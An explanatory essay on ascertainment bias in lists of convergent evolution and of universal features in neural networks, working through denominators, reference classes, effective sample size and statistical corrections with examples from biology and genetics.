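# Ascertainment bias in catalogues of convergent evolution and universal network features

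## Why lists of repeated solutions are read as evidence of necessity

Convergent evolution is the independent evolution of similar traits in separate lineages, and biologists have compiled long catalogues of it. Researchers who study the insides of artificial neural networks have similarly reported many cases of separately trained networks developing the same internal parts. Many people read both as evidence that a task forces a particular structure on whatever performs it. But both records consist mostly of matches and rarely include lineages or networks that handled the same task in another way, so a reader can't tell whether the matches make up nine cases in ten or one in a hundred. This distortion is called ascertainment bias, which occurs when the chance that a case is recorded depends on the outcome being studied.

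Anoles, small insect-eating lizards of the Caribbean, are a clear example of convergence. On the larger islands, most species belong to one of a few types, according to where they live. Those that run along the ground have long legs and small toe pads, while those that live on twigs have short limbs and short tails. The twig lizards of one island look strikingly like those of the next. According to American Scientist's *Replaying Evolution* (2017), the biologist Jonathan Losos and his colleagues found in 1998 that a lizard's closest relatives are usually the other types on its own island, and almost never its lookalikes elsewhere. The same set of types must therefore have evolved separately on each island, rather than each type evolving once and then spreading.

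Another example, described in the review *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018), is pitcher plants. Several unrelated genera evolved these insect-trapping leaves in similar habitats, with waterlogged soil, plenty of light and few nutrients. Some biologists use "convergence" only for lineages that had already diverged widely, and speak of parallel evolution when the ancestors were alike. Blount and colleagues use "convergence" for both because the line is often hard to draw, and the broad sense is the natural one for counting cases.

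### Gould's tape and the catalogues

Biologists usually frame the dispute over convergence with a thought experiment from *Wonderful Life*, a 1989 book by the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould. Gould asked whether the living world we know would reappear if the tape of life were rewound to some point in the distant past, everything after that point were erased, and the tape ran again. He thought it would not, because he held that evolution is contingent, meaning that each outcome depends on a chain of earlier events that did not have to happen. "I doubt that anything like Homo sapiens would ever evolve again," he wrote. The philosopher John Beatty pointed out that Gould sometimes imagined a rerun from exactly the same start and sometimes one with a tiny change at the outset. Biologists have since designed tests of both versions.

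Simon Conway Morris, a Cambridge palaeontologist, drew the opposite conclusion from the same fossils, the early animals of the Burgess Shale in Canada. In *Life's Solution* (2003) he gathered many convergences and wrote that "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited". George McGhee, who compiled another large catalogue covering many levels of life and groups of organisms, attributed the repetition to the "limited numbers of ways to solve a functional problem" that physics and geometry allow.

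Speed and Arbuckle (2016), in *Quantification provides a conceptual basis for convergent evolution*, explain why repeated solutions can be read as evidence of necessity. For many biological functions there may be few ways to do the job well. Only a few body shapes can fly, for instance. Even where many designs would work, most may take too many resources to build. Natural selection would then lead many lineages to the same few forms. If that is right, the range of living things has limits, and biologists could in principle predict much of it. Some who hold this view also expect life on an Earth-like planet to look much like life here.

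Blount and colleagues point out that reading repeated solutions as evidence of necessity assumes that the same selective conditions recur, that there are few good solutions, and that populations reach those solutions more or less inevitably. They especially doubt the last two assumptions. They do grant that the catalogues changed minds. Until fairly recently, biologists thought adaptive convergence was a rare exception, but it has proved more common than most of them would have expected two decades earlier. A list is good evidence on that point, since enough examples can refute the claim that there are hardly any. Conway Morris and McGhee use the lists to support the stronger claim that the repeated solutions were necessary.

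### The same features in different networks

An artificial neural network is a program made of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by an adjustable number called a weight, then uses the sum to produce its own output. The weights start at random values, and a training procedure adjusts them over many examples until the network does its task well. A number called the seed fixes the random choices of a training run, so two runs that differ only in seed are the closest thing the field has to replicates. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, either in a single neuron or in a direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons. A circuit is a group of features together with the weights that connect them.

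Universality is the claim that different networks trained on similar tasks learn the same features and circuits. It is the third of three claims about neural networks in *Zoom In* (2020). Olah, Cammarata and colleagues labelled all three speculative, but they chose to state universality strongly, as Theodor Schwann did in 1839 with three claims about cells, two of which have lasted and one of which was badly wrong. Other researchers had already found highly correlated neurons in separately trained networks, and researchers widely accepted that the first layer of a network trained on natural images learns much the same simple edge-like filters every time. Olah and colleagues proposed that deeper layers also learn the same features across networks.

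They had studied one image-recognition network, InceptionV1, in great detail. They gave seven arguments that some of its neurons are curve detectors, which respond to a curved line at a particular angle. The images they generated to excite these neurons most showed curves. When they rotated the pictures, the response passed from one neuron to the next. They also wrote the weights of a curve detector by hand, and it behaved much like the original.

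The evidence that other networks contain the same features was much weaker. Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors, and neurons that respond to a boundary between fine and coarse texture, in several well-known vision networks, including some trained on photographs of places instead of the usual ImageNet collection. They wrote that every "non-trivial" vision model they had carefully examined had curve detectors. This is a rough rate, which is more than most biological catalogues offer, but they did not say how many models they had examined, and "non-trivial" could exclude some. Both features are also simple and come from the early layers. Olah and colleagues called the evidence "anecdotal" and said they did not know whether these features were the exception or the rule.

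"Zoom In" argues that correlation between neurons in two networks is not enough to establish universality, because a fur detector and a dog detector will often fire together and are still different features. Researchers would have to characterise several features properly, show that the same features form in many models, and then show that the same weights connect them. If universality held in its strongest form, they could draw up a "periodic table of visual features" and use it on network after network. If it mostly failed, they would have to study a handful of important models one by one and hope that these stopped changing every year. Researchers can also compare networks with brains, as they had already done for grid cells, the neurons that fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves about.

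### From a list to a necessity

Researchers in both fields are trying to establish structural necessity, meaning that anything that performs a task well must contain a given structure. A weaker version of the claim is that nearly all solvers contain it, where a solver is any lineage or network that performs the task well, however it came to do so.

A list is supposed to support such a claim in roughly this way. If ten designs would do a job equally well, and a lineage is equally likely to arrive at any of them, then five lineages chosen in advance will all arrive at the same design only once in ten thousand tries, because each of the other four has a one in ten chance of matching the first. If all five do match, it's reasonable to conclude that the real number of equally good designs is small.

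All of this depends on choosing the five in advance. If a thousand lineages each evolve a solution to the same problem, with the same ten equal designs available, about a hundred will end up with each design. A compiler who is interested in one of the ten and records every case of it will then have an accurate list of about a hundred independent origins, far more than five, for a structure that nine in ten of the lineages do without.

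The strict version of the claim is harder to support, because no number of matches can establish it and one successful solver without the structure refutes it. Blount and colleagues give the example of the aye-aye, a lemur of Madagascar that, like a woodpecker, finds grubs in dead wood and digs them out. The woodpecker uses a hammering beak and a long bristly tongue, while the aye-aye uses chiselling teeth and a long flexible finger. Each lineage adapted the body parts it already had, so extracting grubs does not require a beak. The graded question is whether most animals that start feeding this way evolve something like a beak, and answering it requires a rate.

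Even a correct rate would not rule out another explanation. Two lineages may arrive at the same trait because they inherited the same genes and the same way of building a body, rather than because the task demands it. Blount and colleagues find that close relatives evolve in similar ways more often than distant ones, as one would expect if shared inheritance explains part of the similarity. The vision networks in *Zoom In* are related more loosely. They are all convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, and most learned from the same photographs. It's hard to say how much of their agreement comes from the task of seeing and how much from that common background.

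### What geneticists learned from small families

Human geneticists ran into the problem of selective records more than a century ago, and in their case the size of the error can be calculated exactly. A recessive condition appears only in a child who inherits a faulty copy of a gene from both parents. If both parents are carriers, who have one faulty copy and no symptoms, each child has a one-in-four chance of the condition. In 1902 the physician Archibald Garrod published data on families with alkaptonuria, a rare recessive condition that shows up in the urine. According to Memorial University's *Ascertainment Bias in Genetic Pedigree Analysis*, 19 of the 48 children in those families had it, while the one-in-four rule predicts 12.

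Garrod counted correctly, but his table left out carrier couples whose children were all healthy, because they had no reason to see him. Families with several affected children were also more likely to seek advice than families with one.

On average, among sixteen pairs of carrier parents with two children each, nine will have two healthy children (3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16), one will have two affected children (1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16), and the other six will have one of each.

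| Affected children in the family | Families | Children | Affected children |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 18 | 0 |
| One | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Two | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| All families | 16 | 32 | 8 |

Across all sixteen families, 8 of the 32 children are affected, which is the true rate of 25%. A doctor who sees only families with at least one affected child misses the nine families in the first row. He sees seven families with 14 children, of whom 8 are affected, so he calculates a rate of 8/14, or 57%. The error depends on how many families he misses. With five children per family, far fewer carrier couples have no affected children, and the same calculation gives 33%.

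Wilhelm Weinberg, a German physician, published methods for correcting such errors in 1912. The encyclopedia entry *Weinberg, Wilhelm* describes one, which is to ignore the affected children and count their siblings. The table has eight affected children. Six have a healthy sibling, and the two in the last family have each other, so 2 of the 8 siblings are affected, which brings the figure back to 25%.

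The right correction depends on how the families were found. One variant of the sibling method removes one affected child from each family and calculates the affected share of the remaining children. *Exploration of molecular genetic etiology for Korean cochlear implantees*, a study of inherited deafness, still used it in 2014. The variant gives the right answer if a doctor comes across affected children one at a time, so that a family with two of them is twice as likely to enter the record. If he instead tracks down every family with an affected child and enters each family once, the same formula gives one in seven, or 14%, which is too low instead of too high. The statistician Ronald Fisher returned to the problem in 1934 in *The effect of methods of ascertainment upon the estimation of frequencies*.

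### The missing denominator

Weinberg could correct for the missing cases because every family has a definite number of children and a geneticist can find out how the families reached the clinic. Laboratory evolution experiments also have a known total. Since 1988 Richard Lenski's group has kept twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli*, all founded from a single clone, growing in identical conditions. All twelve have become much fitter. Only one, after more than 31,000 generations, evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, although citrate had been in the broth from the start and the ability is highly beneficial there. Twelve in twelve and one in twelve are real rates because Lenski set the number of populations in advance.

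No such list of starters exists in nature. Speed and Arbuckle describe the literature on convergence as strongly biased towards demonstrations of it. Blount and colleagues illustrate the problem with sabre teeth, which evolved at least three times in the Carnivora (the order of cats and dogs) and once each in the creodonts (an extinct group of meat-eating mammals) and the marsupials of South America, presumably for a particular way of killing prey. The list of origins leaves out any lineages that faced the same conditions and never evolved them. "Knowing the denominator is key to determining how repeatable a convergent trend is," they write, and they add that one rarely knows it. The denominator is the full set of cases out of which the matches should be counted, though whether it should include every lineage that faced the task or only those that came to perform it well needs a separate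 argument. If only six lineages ever hunted in that way, five origins would be close to a rule, but if sixty did, sabre teeth would be unusual, and the list of five would look the same in both cases.

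## Deciding which cases belong in the denominator

To turn the five origins of sabre teeth into a rate, we must decide which other lineages to count. The right choice depends on the question, and people use lists of matches to answer two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether a task leads to a structure, meaning how likely a lineage that takes up a way of life is to end up with a particular trait. The second is whether doing the task well requires the structure.

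An estimate of how often a task leads to a structure has to include every independent lineage or training run that faced the task, even those that failed or died out. To find out whether the task requires the structure, a researcher should count only solvers, since a lineage that never managed the task can't show what success depends on. Suppose a hundred lineages face a task, twenty come to do it well, and eighteen of those twenty have the structure. Then 90% of solvers have it, but the task led to it only 18% of the time. A reader who takes 90% as the chance that a lineage facing the task will develop the structure overestimates that chance by a factor of five.

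Lenski's twelve *E. coli* populations give a rough idea of how often the ability to feed on citrate arises, but because only one of them evolved it, they give almost no idea of whether others would have to evolve it the same way.

### Sabre teeth and grubs

Suppose sabre teeth were for killing animals larger than oneself. The tar pits of La Brea, in Los Angeles, contain the bones of sabre-toothed cats, dire wolves and American lions, which lived there during the last ice age among much the same large herbivores. The wolves and lions had no sabre teeth, and their living relatives kill large prey in other ways. Wolves attack in packs, and lions clamp their jaws over the throat or muzzle. So sabre teeth are not strictly necessary for killing large prey, and we can ask instead what share of all hunters of such prey had them.

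To find out whether hunting large prey *leads to* sabre teeth, a researcher would also have to include the meat-eating lineages that lived among large prey and never became good at killing it. It isn't obvious which lineages these are. Foxes live alongside deer, but it would be odd to say that they faced the task of killing adult deer and failed. The researcher could set a cut-off, such as meat-eating mammals above twenty kilograms on continents with larger herbivores. Any cut-off will be somewhat arbitrary, and moving it will change the rate, so the researcher should fix it before examining any teeth.

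Wong (2019), in *The evolutionary contingency thesis and evolutionary idiosyncrasies*, also notes that a form may fail to evolve a second time because a similar form already occupies its niche. If a sabre-toothed cat was already hunting the local bison, nearby wolves did not have the same opportunity, and counting them as trials that failed to produce sabre teeth would make sabre teeth look less likely to evolve than they are.

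Some matches don't belong in the count either. Losos (2011), in *Convergence, Adaptation and Constraint*, points out that large canine teeth probably evolved for catching and eating prey in some mammals, such as the Carnivora, and for defence in others, including some primates and hoofed animals. Counting both groups together would overstate the number of times long canines evolved for hunting.

In the aye-aye and woodpecker example, the solvers are animals that regularly extract grubs from inside wood. The striped possum of New Guinea and northern Australia is a third solver. Much like the aye-aye, it tears at wood with its front teeth and hooks grubs out with one very long finger. Someone collecting cases of long fingers would record the aye-aye and the possum as a striking convergence, but might miss both animals if they collected chisel-shaped beaks instead.

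Whether these animals match also depends on how finely one describes them. The woodpecker and the aye-aye both have a hard tool for opening wood and a thin one for drawing out the grub, so at that level of detail all three animals match. Wong gives the example of the peregrine falcon. Flying and wings have each evolved several times, but pointed, stiff-feathered wings might have evolved only once. Wong credits the point about description to several philosophers, including Kim Sterelny in *Another view of life* (2005). Neither level of description is wrong, but the claim that grub-eating requires "a chisel and a probe" is much weaker than the claim that it requires a beak, and evidence for the weaker claim doesn't support the stronger one.

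### Describing the task without naming the answer

Any case belongs to many groups, and each group can give a different rate. Philosophers and statisticians call the difficulty of choosing among them the reference-class problem. The problem is worst here when a niche is defined by its solution. If the niche is "sabre-toothed predator", every occupant has sabre teeth, so the rate is 100% by definition. "Predators that kill with a deep stab of the canines" is only slightly better. The description of the task has to leave out the structure, so that a lineage could in principle perform the task without it.

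McGhee's prediction about Europa, a moon of Jupiter, meets this condition. He wrote that any large, fast-swimming organisms in its oceans would have streamlined, spindle-shaped bodies, like a porpoise or a shark. One can measure an animal's speed without knowing its shape, so the prediction could turn out to be false. Powell and Mariscal (2015), in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, object to a different part of it, McGhee's expectation that the creatures would "look very similar" to a shark. Squid are also spindle-shaped but otherwise resemble sharks very little. The evidence supports a spindle shape much better than any closer resemblance to sharks.

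The opposite mistake is to define the task so narrowly that each lineage has its own. Anyone who believes in necessity can then dismiss a non-matching case by saying that its circumstances must have been different. Powell and Mariscal admit that it's unclear which conditions must match for a different outcome to count as a failure to converge.

Darwin's orchids show how hard it can be to tell whether two species faced the same problem. Wong recounts that Darwin thought the same insects visited various orchid species, which used them in very different ways. *Orchis mascula* has sticky pollen sacs that attach to a feeding insect, while *Catasetum saccatum* shoots its pollen at the visitor. These look like two solutions to one problem, but Wong concedes that the plants might turn out to rely on different insects, in which case they had different problems. Botanists could settle that by watching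 which insects come. This is the right kind of evidence because it doesn't depend on the shape of the flower.

The biologist Arnold Kluge argued that the white fur of the Arctic fox, the white fur of the Arctic hare and the white feathers of the ptarmigan are unique historical events that researchers can't count together as replicates. Losos replies that researchers can compare what the traits do, by measuring the colour of each coat and testing whether it hides the animal better than the ancestral colour did. The same approach works for deciding what counts as a solver. *Replaying Life's Tape*, Beatty's 2006 article on Gould, describes how researchers tested Anolis lizards by chasing them along rods of different widths and recording their speed and agility.

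Measuring performance first also reveals alternative solutions. Losos cites burrowing rodents, some of which dig with their forelegs and others with their hind legs or teeth. He also cites labrid fish, which can produce the same suction with many different jaw structures. Wong reports that the number of workable designs affects how often evolution repeats itself. In the threespine stickleback, a small fish, the shape of the lower jaw closely determines how it performs, whereas two other feeding structures can have many shapes and perform the same. Researchers found less repeated evolution in those two structures.

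Appearance can also mislead in the other direction. Some prehistoric lycophytes, relatives of today's clubmosses, were shaped like trees. Losos notes that they lacked tissues that living trees have and would have had trouble staying tall for long, so they probably shot up only late in life to reproduce. They would count as solvers under a definition based on appearance, but not under one that required plants to stay tall for many years.

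A trait's history matters when asking why it evolved, but much less when asking what it requires to work. Cerca, in *A simple conceptual framework and nomenclature*, suggests that wings may have evolved under different pressures in insects, birds, pterodactyls and bats, since flight can help an animal find mates, escape predators or hunt. If so, it would be a mistake to count all four groups as evidence that predators drive their prey to evolve wings. All four still count as evidence about what flying requires, because they can all fly.

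Researchers who compare neural networks can make the same mistake. Olah and colleagues found that "non-trivial" vision models had curve detectors. This is informative if they meant models above a certain size or accuracy, but true by definition if "non-trivial" partly meant having recognisable features. A safer rule is to call a network a solver if it labels a set share of new images correctly, and to choose that share before examining the network's features. If the question is what training leads to, the trials are all the runs that researchers started, including those that never reached the required accuracy. It's harder to decide which training settings to include, because a researcher can adjust them until the structure appears.

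The wording of the task matters in the same way. The claim that a network trained to sort photographs of dogs, boats and mushrooms develops curve detectors is interesting because the task doesn't specify them, whereas a network trained to detect curves will contain something that detects curves.

### How many separate trials there are

Even when the task, the structure and the solvers are all well defined, the count can mislead if the trials are not independent. Three-spined sticklebacks lost much of their pelvic armour separately in many glacial lakes, and Powell and Mariscal note that natural selection switched off the same gene, *Pitx1*, each time. In salamanders, having fewer cells in the limb bud can reduce the toes from five to four, so many species that evolved smaller bodies or larger cells lost a toe. In both cases the lineages inherited a way of building the body that made one change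 easy. Neural networks can also share a background, which includes their training photographs, architecture (the arrangement of units and layers) and training recipe.

Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several people in one household, and they have a formula for it. Let r be the correlation between the outcomes of two trials in the same group. It is 0 when knowing one outcome tells you nothing about the other, and 1 when the two always agree. The variance of an average measures how much it would bounce around if one repeated the whole study. For m independent trials, it is 1/m times the variance of a single trial. If every pair of trials has correlation r, it is (1 + (m − 1)r)/m times that variance instead. So a group of m related trials is only as informative as m / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. For n trials in equal groups of m, where the groups are independent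 of each other, the effective number of trials is

n / (1 + (m − 1)r).

Ten related populations with r = 0.8 therefore count as 10/8.2, or about 1.2.

| Trials | How they are grouped | r within a group | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One group | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | One group | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 50 | Five groups of ten | 0.8 | 6.1 |
| 10 | Ten unrelated lineages | – | 10 |

Adding relatives to a single group barely increases the effective number of independent cases, which can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation between group members. Adding a new, unrelated group increases it far more than adding another hundred relatives would.

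Relatedness also undermines the argument from coincidence. Five independent lineages with ten equally good designs open to them would almost never all match, so a match seems to show that there are fewer good designs. But suppose the five are related, and there is a 0.8 probability that they share an inherited bias that leads them all to the same design. Otherwise, each evolves one of the ten independently and at random. The correlation between any two is then 0.8, and the chance that all five match is just over 80%, so their agreement would be almost no evidence of how many good designs exist.

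Researchers cannot estimate r from one group alone. If all ten populations have the trait, the cause could be the task or their shared ancestry, and the data would look the same either way. To separate the two, researchers need to compare several groups with different backgrounds and check whether outcomes vary more between groups than within them.

The value of r also depends on how broad the claim is. A hundred runs of one network design on the same photographs, differing only in seed, are independent trials of what that design learns from those photographs. For a claim about vision networks in general, the runs all belong to one group, and if r were 0.5 they would count as about two independent trials.

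Lineages with a shared background are more likely to evolve the same trait, so it is more surprising when they don't. Wong considers different outcomes stronger evidence of contingency when the lineages had similar development than when they already differed. The aye-aye and the woodpecker started with very different bodies, so it isn't very surprising that they evolved different tools. American lions and the sabre-toothed cats of La Brea both belonged to the cat family, so the difference in their teeth is stronger evidence.

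### The dispute over natural replications

Defenders of the catalogues, such as Conway Morris and McGhee, treat each independent origin as something like a rerun of Gould's tape of life. Powell and Mariscal accept that some convergences can play this role, but argue that the catalogues mix very different kinds of cases. They call repeated evolution "Gouldian repetition" when it depends on an inherited way of building bodies that could easily have been different. Gould himself expected such repetition, and gave the example of crustaceans that repeatedly turned walking legs into feeding limbs. Only the remaining cases, which Powell and Mariscal call "true convergence", count against his view.

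On this view, a long list of independent origins can be weak evidence. Ant mimicry has evolved more than 70 times in insects and spiders, but it needs ants, and ants may be an accident of life's history. Beetle-pollinated flowers, with more than 20 origins, depend on beetles in the same way. Powell and Mariscal give more weight to traits that are specific, that evolved through different developmental machinery, and that depend only on common conditions such as light or water. Their best candidate is the image-forming eye, whose camera type evolved separately in vertebrates, molluscs and single-celled organisms.

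They reject the Anolis lizards, which Beatty and Losos had both taken as evidence against Gould. The lizards on different islands began with very similar bodies and development, so their convergence can't show that quite different animals would have evolved the same forms. This seems right, but it addresses only half of Gould's thesis. Beatty separates the claim that evolution can reach different outcomes from the same start from the claim that different starts lead to different outcomes. Close relatives in similar environments are well suited to testing the first claim, and Gould himself suggested looking for such natural experiments. The lizards are good replicates for predicting how anoles would evolve on another Caribbean island, but poor ones for predicting how frogs would evolve there.

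Researchers can also discount related lineages too heavily. Losos argues that when lineages evolve the same trait through the same genes, the genes didn't necessarily force it on them. The trait might have evolved because it was the best available, which researchers can test by producing alternatives through selective breeding or genetic manipulation and measuring whether they work worse. Powell and Mariscal make a similar point about eyes. The gene *Pax-6* sets off eye development in both vertebrates and arthropods, but experiments suggest that it isn't responsible for the particular features that make their eyes alike. Shared genes reduce the number of independent trials only to the extent that they steer lineages towards the trait.

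Powell and Mariscal discuss the missing cases in their conclusion. Roughly 70 lineages have eyespots, simple patches that sense light, and the vast majority never evolved an eye with a distinct lens. Powell and Mariscal answer that this ratio is beside the point, because Gould claimed that many important outcomes would not appear at all in thousands of replays of the history of life. If each of 70 lineages had a 2% chance of evolving a lens, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.98^70, or about 76%. With 200 lineages it is 98%. So a lens could be close to inevitable in the history of life and still be very unlikely in any one lineage. That is a good reply to Gould in defence of convergence, but it doesn't support the claim that sensing light leads to a lens, because the lineages without a lens are most of the evidence on that claim.

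Wong thinks forms that evolved only once should be counted too. The platypus seems to be one, although streams and ponds are everywhere. Such cases might arise because the environment was unique, because selection was weak or depended on chance mutations, because several solutions were equally good, or because of an unlikely past event. Wong argues that each explanation undermines the "robust view of life", on which similar environments recur and reliably produce the same forms. Wong also insists that anyone claiming a form is repeatable must state the range of circumstances the claim covers, which determines the denominator, since a form could be repeatable within mammals but not across all animals.

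Wong weighs the two kinds of case together by treating each observed form as a coin toss that comes up either "evolved once" or "evolved repeatedly". If researchers examined 100 forms in South America and found that 64 had evolved once and 36 repeatedly, the best estimate of the degree of contingency there would be 0.64. The calculation assumes that the observations are independent and use the same level of description, and that each kind carries equal weight.

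The model counts forms, but the denominators that matter here consist of lineages. A trait that evolved in five of six lineages and a trait that evolved in five of sixty each count as one convergence. Wong says that a single origin among 12,000 populations would be stronger evidence of contingency than a single origin among twelve, but the coin-toss model omits the number of populations that had the opportunity to evolve the trait. The estimate of 0.64 also holds only if researchers are as likely to record a one-off as a convergence.

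## Calculating what the omitted cases can do to a conclusion

If researchers are three times as likely to record a repeated form as a one-off, correcting for this reduces Wong's 36 repeated forms to 12, against 64 one-offs, and raises the degree of contingency from 0.64 to 0.84. If they are instead twice as likely to record a one-off, the correction increases the 36 to 72 and lowers the degree of contingency to 0.47.

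The same adjustment works for a denominator made up of solvers. Call a solver with the structure a match and a solver without it an exception. Let p be the share of solvers that are matches, a the reporting probability of a match, and b the reporting probability of an exception. Out of N solvers, the record will on average contain Npa matches and N(1 − p)b exceptions. Dividing the first number by the second removes N and leaves

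reported odds = true odds × (a / b),

where the odds are the number of matches per exception. Suppose 20% of 1,000 solvers have the structure, and that researchers report 90% of matches but only 5% of exceptions.

| | All solvers | Reporting probability | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | 200 | 0.9 | 180 |
| Exceptions | 800 | 0.05 | 40 |
| Share that are matches | 20% | | 82% |

The true odds are 0.25 and the ratio of reporting probabilities is 18, so the reported odds are 0.25 × 18 = 4.5, which corresponds to 82% of the listed cases. The reporting probabilities affect this result only through their ratio, so a compiler who finds twice as many cases of both kinds will have a longer list that still shows 82%.

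Readers rarely know how much more likely researchers are to report a match than an exception, but they can work out how large that ratio would have to be to change their minds. Suppose a catalogue contains 18 matches and 2 exceptions, or odds of nine to one. The true share of matches would be below half only if researchers were more than nine times as likely to report a match as an exception. It would be below 80% if they were more than 2.25 times as likely. Judging whether such a ratio is plausible is often easier than estimating the actual ratio.

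Omissions can also hide convergence. Suppose 80% of solvers share a structure, but biologists publish only one in ten of these matches because the structure is ordinary. They publish four in ten of the exceptions, because oddities like the aye-aye's finger are more interesting. The true odds of 4 to 1 are then multiplied by the ratio of the publication rates, 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, so the published odds are 1 to 1 and only half of the published solvers have the structure.

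The formula doesn't help when the record contains no exceptions, because the reported odds are then infinite whatever the ratio. Much of the biological record has this form. In *On the Limits of Diversity*, a review of McGhee's book *Convergent Evolution*, Klimentidis (2012) writes that McGhee gives a table for each trait, listing the lineages that converged on it.

### What a bare list of matches can show

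A table like McGhee's shows that a structure evolved at least a certain number of times. To judge how strongly this suggests that the structure is necessary, one can compare how probable at least that many origins would be if the structure were nearly necessary and if it were rare.

Suppose 200 lineages faced a task and the table lists five origins of a structure. If each lineage had a 95% chance of evolving it, at least five origins would be practically certain. If each had a 5% chance, the expected number of origins would be ten, and the probability of at least five would still be 0.97. Finding at least five origins is therefore only 1.03 times as probable at the 95% rate as at the 5% rate, and should hardly change anyone's opinion about which rate is correct.

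The same five origins mean much more if fewer lineages faced the task.

| Lineages that faced the task | Chance of at least five origins at a 5% rate | How strongly five origins favour a 95% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.003 | 390 to 1 |
| 60 | 0.18 | 5.5 to 1 |
| 100 | 0.56 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 200 | 0.97 | 1.03 to 1 |

Checking all 200 lineages would settle the question. If a researcher found the structure in ten of them, that result would be 19^180 times (a 231-digit number) as probable at a 5% rate as at a 95% rate. Finding it in exactly five would also be overwhelming evidence against near-necessity.

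Genetic data can supply the denominator that lists of traits lack. *Adaptive molecular convergence is pervasive across deep time* compares the genes of 86 species of medusozoans, the group that includes jellyfish. For each gene family, the researchers looked for pairs of branches in its family tree that had made the same changes to a protein unusually often, compared with the rate of matching changes that leave the protein unaltered. They found 426,322 such pairs among the nearly 470 million they tested, or 0.091%, spread over 8,991 of the 9,194 gene families. Convergence therefore occurred in almost every gene family but in very few of the pairs tested. "Pervasive" is a fair word for the first finding, but predicting whether two given branches will converge requires the second.

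### Correcting for a known listing rule

Readers who know how cases were selected for a list can sometimes correct for the effect of that selection. A list of convergences has one selection rule by definition, since a structure must have evolved at least twice to be included.

Suppose many tasks each have ten independent trials, and each trial has a 20% chance of producing the structure in question. No trial produces it in 11% of the tasks, and exactly one does in 27%, so a catalogue that requires at least two origins omits 38% of the tasks. The listed tasks average 2.77 origins, compared with 2 across all tasks, and a reader who divides by ten will estimate the chance at 28%.

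The correction is to ask how probable each observed count is among the tasks that could have been listed. For a task with k origins in n trials, the corrected likelihood is

C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k) / [1 − (1 − p)^n − np(1 − p)^(n − 1)].

The numerator is the usual probability of k origins in n trials, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose the k trials in which they occur. The denominator is the probability of at least two origins, which is 1 minus the chance of none and the chance of exactly one. Statisticians call this ratio a conditional likelihood and estimate p as the value that makes it largest. For a long list of tasks that average 2.77 origins in ten trials, this estimate is 20%, the true value.

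It can also change the estimate for a single listed task considerably.

| Origins in ten trials | Simple estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 30% | 24% |
| 4 | 40% | 38% |

The estimated rate in the first row is zero, even though the structure did evolve, because a task needs at least two origins to get onto the list. If the structure were extremely rare, almost every listed task would have exactly two origins, so seeing two gives no reason to prefer a higher rate. The correction matters much less for structures with well over two origins.

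The calculation requires the number of trials, which here is the number of lineages that could have evolved the trait. An average of 2.77 listed origins fits ten lineages with a 20% chance each, but it fits 200 lineages with a chance of slightly under 1% each almost as well. If the number of lineages is unknown, correcting for the listing rule can't establish the chance per lineage.

The calculation also assumes that every task has the same p. Suppose half the tasks have a 5% chance per trial and half have a 35% chance, which still averages 20%. With ten trials each, 9% of the first kind and 91% of the second will reach at least two origins, so 91% of the listed tasks will be the more repeatable kind. Someone who generalised from the list to all tasks would conclude that evolution is much more repeatable than it is, even if every entry were accurate.

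### The same problem in building family trees

Biologists who reconstruct family trees from anatomy have used this correction for more than twenty years. They compare species on a set of characters, such as whether a species has wings, and estimate how much evolution happened along each branch. They usually record only characters that vary among the species, because a character that is the same in all of them can't help to group them. This makes it look as if every character changes.

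In the lecture *Discrete Morphology Models*, the phylogeneticist Paul Lewis (2026) introduces the correction with road accidents. He drew 100,000 random weekly counts for a junction that averages 0.2 accidents a week, and 81,860 of the weeks had none. Someone who recorded only the other weeks would get an average of 1.106, more than five times too high. Dividing the probability of each count by the probability of at least one accident brings the estimate down to 0.205. At that rate, about 18.5% of weeks should have at least one accident, so the 18,140 recorded weeks imply a total of about 98,000, including the unrecorded ones.

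Lewis then simulated characters evolving on a tree of four species, removed the characters that were the same in all four, and estimated the lengths of the five branches. The length of a branch is the average number of changes per character along it.

| | Branch A | Branch B | Branch C | Branch D | Interior branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True length | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Estimate without correction | 241,750 | 0.43 | 54.65 | 143,950 | 0.02 |
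| Estimate with correction | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The correction divides the ordinary likelihood of each character by the probability that a character varies. Lewis proposed it for anatomical data in his 2001 paper *A likelihood approach to estimating phylogeny from discrete morphological character data*, and he credits the idea of conditioning on variability to a 1992 paper by Joseph Felsenstein.

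Anatomists also tend to leave out characters in which only one species differs, and this pushes some estimates the other way. All such changes happen on the outermost branches of a tree, so omitting them makes those branches look too short, as *Including autapomorphies is important for paleontological tip-dating with clocklike data* points out. A researcher therefore needs to know which cases are missing before choosing a correction.

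The estimates in both of Lewis's examples are so accurate partly because he generated the data from the same model that he used to correct them. If the record had also covered a second junction where accidents were impossible, no calculation on the recorded weeks could reveal that junction's empty weeks. Likewise, a list of origins contains no information about lineages that could never have evolved the structure. Varying rates also complicate the method for trees. According to the 2025 data release for *On the Mkv model with among-character rate variation*, there are two ways to apply the correction when characters evolve at different rates, and nobody had previously examined how the two adjustments interact.

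### How many missing exceptions would overturn a claim

Most lists have no known selection rule to correct for. A reader can still calculate how many unreported exceptions would make a claim false, and then ask whether that many could plausibly exist.

Suppose someone lists 20 matches and no exceptions, and claims that at least 90% of solvers have the structure. With two unreported exceptions, the share would be 20/22, or 91%, and the claim would still hold. With three, it would be 20/23, or 87%, and the claim would be false. In general, a claim that at least a share t of solvers have the structure fails when the number of exceptions exceeds the number of matches times (1 − t)/t. For 90%, the limit is one exception for every nine matches, so 11 missing exceptions would refute the claim even if the list had 90 matches. Refuting the claim that most solvers have the structure would take at least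 20 missing exceptions for a list of 20 matches, compared with only three for the 90% claim.

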